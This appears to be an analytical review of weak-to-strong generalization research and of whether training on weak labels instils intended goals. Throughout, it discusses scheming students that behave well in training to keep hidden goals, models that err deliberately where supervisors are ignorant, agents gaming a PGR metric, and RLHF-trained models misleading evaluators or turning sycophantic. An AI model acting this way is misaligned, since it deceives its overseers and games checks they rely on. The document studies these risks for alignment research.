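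So far, the evidence better supports using "salience" to describe which concepts a student adopts than to explain why it adopts them. Prompting and label-free training show that some large models already have the intended concept, and the checkpoints show that pretraining matters. But in most of these experiments, researchers inferred that a concept was salient because they managed to elicit it. Before treating salience as an explanation, they would need to be able to predict which of two familiar concepts a student will adopt.

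## Whether results on labels carry over to goals

Even if weak labels reliably made a classifier use the intended concept, we could not yet conclude that an agent trained in a similar way would pursue what the labels express. A classifier labels the inputs people give it, while a goal also affects what a system does without being asked, including when nobody would notice.

### The reward-model task

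Of the tasks Burns and colleagues tested, reward modelling comes closest to giving a model a goal. In RLHF, the reward model scores an assistant's answers and training reinforces the ones with high scores, so whatever the reward model has learned becomes the assistant's target. Naive fine-tuning did worst on this task. It usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF in its present form will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

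They leave open why reward modelling lags behind the language tasks. One possible reason is that human preferences are noisy, but random noise in the test labels would not lower PGR. Suppose random slips reverse a share q of the raters' choices. A model that picks the better answer with probability a then matches the recorded choice with probability

(1 − q) · a + q · (1 − a) = q + (1 − 2q) · a

Noise in the test labels shrinks every difference in accuracy by the same factor, 1 − 2q, where q is the share of labels reversed. This factor cancels out of the PGR. For example, if the supervisor, student and ceiling model pick the better answer 70, 72 and 90 per cent of the time, the PGR is 0.1. If slips reverse a fifth of the labels, the measured accuracies become 62, 63.2 and 74 per cent, and the PGR is still 0.1. Noise in the training data could change the PGR, because it could harm the three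 models by different amounts. To measure that effect, researchers would have to vary only the training noise.

There may also be no single concept behind the preferences. Raters may care about accuracy, tone, length and safety, and each may weigh them differently. A pretrained model could understand all of these and still have no concept of the mixture that one company's raters applied. It would then have to learn the mixture from the labels, and would learn it badly if the labels were weak.

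Some evidence suggests this isn't the whole explanation. PGR rose when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, so part of the shortfall came from failing to elicit what the model could already learn to use. Anthropic's AI agents also closed nearly all of the gap on a different set of chat preferences, which would be surprising if the strong model had no concept of what the raters liked. But neither result compares simple preferences with mixed ones. Researchers could make that comparison by asking some raters to judge only accuracy and others to judge the answers overall.

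The third candidate explanation is that the student can learn the supervisor's errors. For instance, a small reward model might favour long or confident answers, and a student could easily learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues tested only part of this explanation. Stopping training at the best moment recovered little of the gap, so errors copied late in training cannot be the main cause, but errors learned from the start still could be.

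### What the step from labels to goals assumes

Burns and colleagues do not claim that accurate labels are enough to align a model. They describe a plan in which developers first elicit a judgement from a superhuman model, such as whether an action puts people at risk or whether some code has a security flaw. In the best case, developers could turn this judgement into a reward model and use it to train an assistant. If the judgement is too fragile for that, people could still consult it by hand. The plan's first aim is to align a model that can take over alignment research.

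The plan depends on assumptions that Burns and colleagues say are not necessarily true by default. The first is that pretrained models are not already deceptive. They expect these models to be highly intelligent but to have no long-term goals of their own. If this is false, a model might choose its answers to serve some other purpose, and fine-tuning could change the answers without changing the purpose.

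A strong model that is not deceptive could label the data better than a weak supervisor. The best reason to use the supervisor's labels anyway is that a pretrained model has no information about which concept its trainers have in mind. Weak labels can indicate that concept, as they might have done in the experiment with poems about the sun.

The second assumption is that the intended concept is natural to the model, and that the model extends it to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Labels cover only cases on which the supervisor has an opinion, and two concepts can fit all of those labels but differ on other cases. A classifier that learns the wrong concept may answer an unusual question incorrectly. The error is more serious in an agent, which can act to bring the unusual cases about. For example, an agent that confuses safety with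 the appearance of safety has a reason to create situations in which the two differ.

The third assumption is that the concept withstands optimization, or that developers can get by with very little of it. Accuracy on a test set is an average over ordinary examples, whereas training an assistant amounts to a search for whatever scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, but the reward model scores it above every good answer. This flaw would lower the reward model's accuracy on random pairs of answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points. If a system generates many answers and gives the one with the highest score, the flaw matters much more:

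| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen answer is harmful (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63 |

Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train an assistant against them, so their results do not test this assumption. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which discusses pairing the technique with ways to help people supervise better, calls robustness to optimization an important unstudied question.

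The remaining assumptions are about the circumstances in which developers would carry out the plan. Progress must be gradual enough for them to use somewhat superhuman models before much stronger ones arrive. These first models must be good enough to do the research, so that supervision has to bridge a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective computing power. Developers must also be able to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization* objects that the superhuman researcher will probably have to settle those questions itself, and that nobody would know whether it had succeeded. Another replies that settling them may be unnecessary if people use the researcher only for uncontroversial problems, such as extending life.

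Even if all of these assumptions hold, an accurate and robust reward model identifies the behaviour that training should reinforce but does not determine why the assistant behaves that way. Carlsmith's schemers behave well in training in order to gain power later, and a better reward model would not by itself remove that motive.

### Why a schemer could give the same answers

A student could understand the intended concept perfectly but have some other long-term goal, and behave well so that training won't change that goal. The table compares this student with two others, assuming that each follows its own rule perfectly.

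| Student | Answers in training where the supervisor is wrong | Answers in a test with known answers | Answers nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to give correct answers | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Imitates the supervisor | Wrong | Wrong where the supervisor is wrong | What the supervisor would say |
| Schemes | Whatever it expects training to favour | Correct, if it expects the testers to know | Whatever serves its goal |

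A scheming model that aimed only to reduce the loss would imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors, and its PGR would fall towards zero. A student outperforming its supervisor is therefore slight evidence that the student is not competently gaming its training in this way. But the students in these experiments were pretrained models with no obvious long-term goals, so few people would have expected them to scheme.

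A schemer might also conclude that its trainers wanted correct answers and would check them. It would then give correct answers in the test and have a high PGR, so only the last column reliably separates it from a student with the intended goal. Weak-to-strong experiments cannot fill in that column, because they need known answers to calculate PGR.

As Carlsmith points out, a schemer needs the intended concept too. Evidence that a model has the concept and can readily apply it is therefore consistent both with the model having adopted the concept as its goal and with it using the concept to appear well behaved. The evidence does count against the possibility that the model is too confused about the concept to do either.

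### Students trained towards two objectives

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied students that have to satisfy both a weak supervisor and a conflicting objective. The intended concept was harmlessness, so the student had to identify the less harmful of two answers. The supervisor trained on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs and then labelled another 4,000 for the student. A third set of 4,000 was used for testing. The models came mainly from the GPT-2 and OPT series, and some experiments used Mistral and Llama models.

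The researchers trained each student in three ways:

- *No conflict*: the student learns only from the weak labels.
- *Explicit conflict*: whenever the student favours the harmful answer, an extra loss term pushes it further in that direction.
- *Implicit conflict*: the student also learns from 4,000 correct labels for helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

They then looked at the cases that the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. Their *deception score* is the share of these cases in which the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor does not. A model counts as knowing an answer if it gives that answer a probability of at least 0.75 after training on correct labels.

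On reward modelling, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher when the student was more capable and lower when the supervisor was more capable. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models directly on the supervisor's choices, leaving out how confident it was. Training only on correct, high-confidence labels did not reduce the score, while training through an intermediate model reduced it somewhat. Each result comes from a single run.

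Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger students may sense what their supervisor does not know and choose to go wrong there. But the explicit conflict could produce much of this pattern in a student that senses nothing, as some arithmetic that is not in their paper illustrates. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless answer, and M the probability that the student gives to it. While M is below 0.5, the student's loss is

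CE(M, w) + α · CE(M, 0)

This is smallest when M = w / (1 + α). The main experiments set α to 0.5, so the extra term can keep the student on the harmful side only if w / 1.5 is below 0.5, which means w is below 0.75. This is also the threshold below which a case counts as unknown to the supervisor. A student that fitted each label separately would therefore make all its new errors on cases unknown to the supervisor, simply because the weak labels counteract the extra term less there.

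The same arithmetic could explain why the score rises with the student's ability. A stronger student knows more of what its supervisor does not, so more errors would fall in that area by chance. Yang and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the score with the area's share of all cases. The score grew faster, and they concluded that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive. But if new errors can fall only where the supervisor is unsure, the right comparison is with the area's share of the unsure cases. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about 60 per cent of cases, and the part of these that the student knows grows from 12 to 24 per cent of all cases. Errors spread evenly over the unsure cases would then raise the score from 0.2 to 0.4, a rise of 20 percentage points, while the area's share of all cases rose by only 12.

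Real students generalize from one case to another, so they will not follow this calculation exactly. The calculation also does not cover the implicit conflict or the experiments without the supervisor's confidence, which are better evidence that a second objective tends to cause errors where the supervisor is ignorant. This pattern matters for oversight whatever its cause, because the supervisor will not notice those errors. It is weak evidence about scheming, since the researchers supplied the conflicting objective and the students did not need to plan to satisfy it.

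Yang and colleagues also looked for deception in a setting without conflict, by comparing weakly supervised students with students trained on correct labels. Stronger students again made a larger share of their errors in cases where they should have known the answer and the supervisor did not. But the weak labels are also wrong more often in those cases, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether deception or the wrong labels explain the result.

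The later study *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure and no deliberate conflict. It measures "blind-spot deception", the share of a student's errors in which the student gives the right answer a score below 0.25 while the supervisor's score is between 0.25 and 0.75. The researchers trained Llama models on two sets of human preferences. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers. Others learned by reinforcement learning, in which people gave feedback to the supervisor (RLHF) and the supervisor gave feedback to the student (RLAIF).

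| Supervisor's training | Student's training | Score, PKU-SafeRLHF | Score, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT | RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.073 |

For each supervisor, the student scored higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Across the eight settings, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how much the student's confidence varied. The standard deviation of that confidence was about 0.12 in the lowest-scoring setting and 0.30 in the highest-scoring one. Part of this correlation follows from the score's definition, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 cannot make very confident errors. Osooli and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. Their measure may help find confident mistakes that a supervisor would miss, but it does not distinguish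 a student that is mistaken from one that is lying.

Such experiments would be better evidence about goals if they measured actions. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a weaker model trained for honesty supervises a stronger one on the stronger model's own attempts at a task. The researchers then put the stronger model under pressure, alone or with other agents, and check whether it takes harmful actions, reports them falsely and keeps up the deception under questioning. This can reveal a model that classifies honesty correctly but does not act honestly, which a test of label accuracy would miss. But a model that recognized the test could still behave well only during the test.

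### What raters intend and what they approve

The correct labels in the reward-model experiments are the raters' choices, so they record what raters approved, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer, and choose the false one in 8 pairs because it sounds more convincing. A student that always picks the true answer would be 92 per cent accurate, while one that predicts the raters perfectly would be 100 per cent accurate. A PGR of 1 on this task could therefore mean that the student has learned exactly what raters approve, including their mistakes.

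Some evidence suggests that training on approval teaches models to seek it at the expense of accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares students that overfit to weak labels with sycophantic assistants, which go along with people even when this makes their answers less accurate. It cites a 2024 study by Wen and co-authors in which models trained with RLHF misled the people evaluating them, and another by Sharma and co-authors that traces sycophancy to biases in human preferences. This is what one would expect if training teaches models to pursue approval where it differs from intent.

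Sycophancy does not prove that a model's goal is approval. A model can learn to agree with people in conversation without pursuing their approval in other situations. Raters also usually approve of correct answers, so most of what an assistant learns from them serves the intended goal and the goal of approval equally well.

Anthropic's AI agents are a more recent example of the same gap. They sometimes gamed PGR "in ways we did not anticipate", although models that capable could probably have explained that the project needed methods that work without access to the answers. So understanding what people intend does not guarantee acting on it. But the project gave the agents a score to improve and did not train them on that score, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about what training on approval instils.

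A weak-to-strong experiment could test more directly whether a strong model learns what raters intend or what they approve. Raters would judge each pair of answers twice, first quickly and then after checking the facts with as much time and help as they needed. Researchers would train the strong model on the quick judgements and score it against the careful ones. Where the two differed, a model that sided with the careful judgements would have learned something closer to what the raters intended, while one that repeated their hasty mistakes on new questions would have learned what they approve.

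### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments can be read as modest evidence that intended goals take little training to instill. Large student models moved towards the correct answers on ethics and common sense after brief training on faulty labels, even though concepts such as fairness are complex. This is some evidence against Hubinger's expectation that training will take a long time to get a pointer to a complex goal right, and it fits Carlsmith's claim that selecting a concept takes little information. However, the supervisor's errors may have been unusually hard to learn.

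The opposing view is that the experiments are only about capability, since a model with bad aims could also classify ethical answers correctly. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* makes the related complaint that existing experiments differ in important ways from the real aim of alignment. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a forum post from late 2025 with the same title as the original paper, grants that one could see only capabilities in the results, but argues that the technique is meant for tasks without reliable feedback and that teaching a model human values is clearly one of them. The post does not conclude that solving weak-to-strong generalization would solve alignment.

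The weight these results deserve as evidence about goals depends partly on what a goal is. If Belrose and Pope are right that a model's goal is only a description of its many learned habits, then changing what governs its answers changes part of its goal, and the experiments are fairly direct evidence about goals. But if a model has an explicit objective that it can pursue separately from what it says, a change in its answers may leave that objective untouched. Hubinger's argument for scheming relies on something like the second view. The two sides can therefore agree on the PGR and still disagree about its relevance, and experiments on labels cannot settle which view is right.

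The forum post also suggests that if the effect works by drawing out behaviour the model has seen in human text, it should reach at most about the best human performance in that text. This limit is a bigger problem for eliciting superhuman skill than for instilling goals such as honesty, which people already understand well. With goals, problems are more likely to arise in cases that people have never considered. The post proposes restricting the labels' total influence to keep a student from eventually mimicking its supervisor. This would help only if the student favoured the intended goal from the start.

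*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* acknowledges that using the technique on tasks nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization", and suggests ways to reduce it. Developers could train an assistant with human raters who have AI help, then check its behaviour independently with a weak-to-strong reward model. They could also train the assistant with the reward model and have people with AI help look for problems it missed. If the two methods disagreed, at least one would have taught its model the wrong thing. Agreement would be more reassuring if the methods were unlikely to make the same mistakes, but an assistant that understood both checks and aimed to pass them could still do so.
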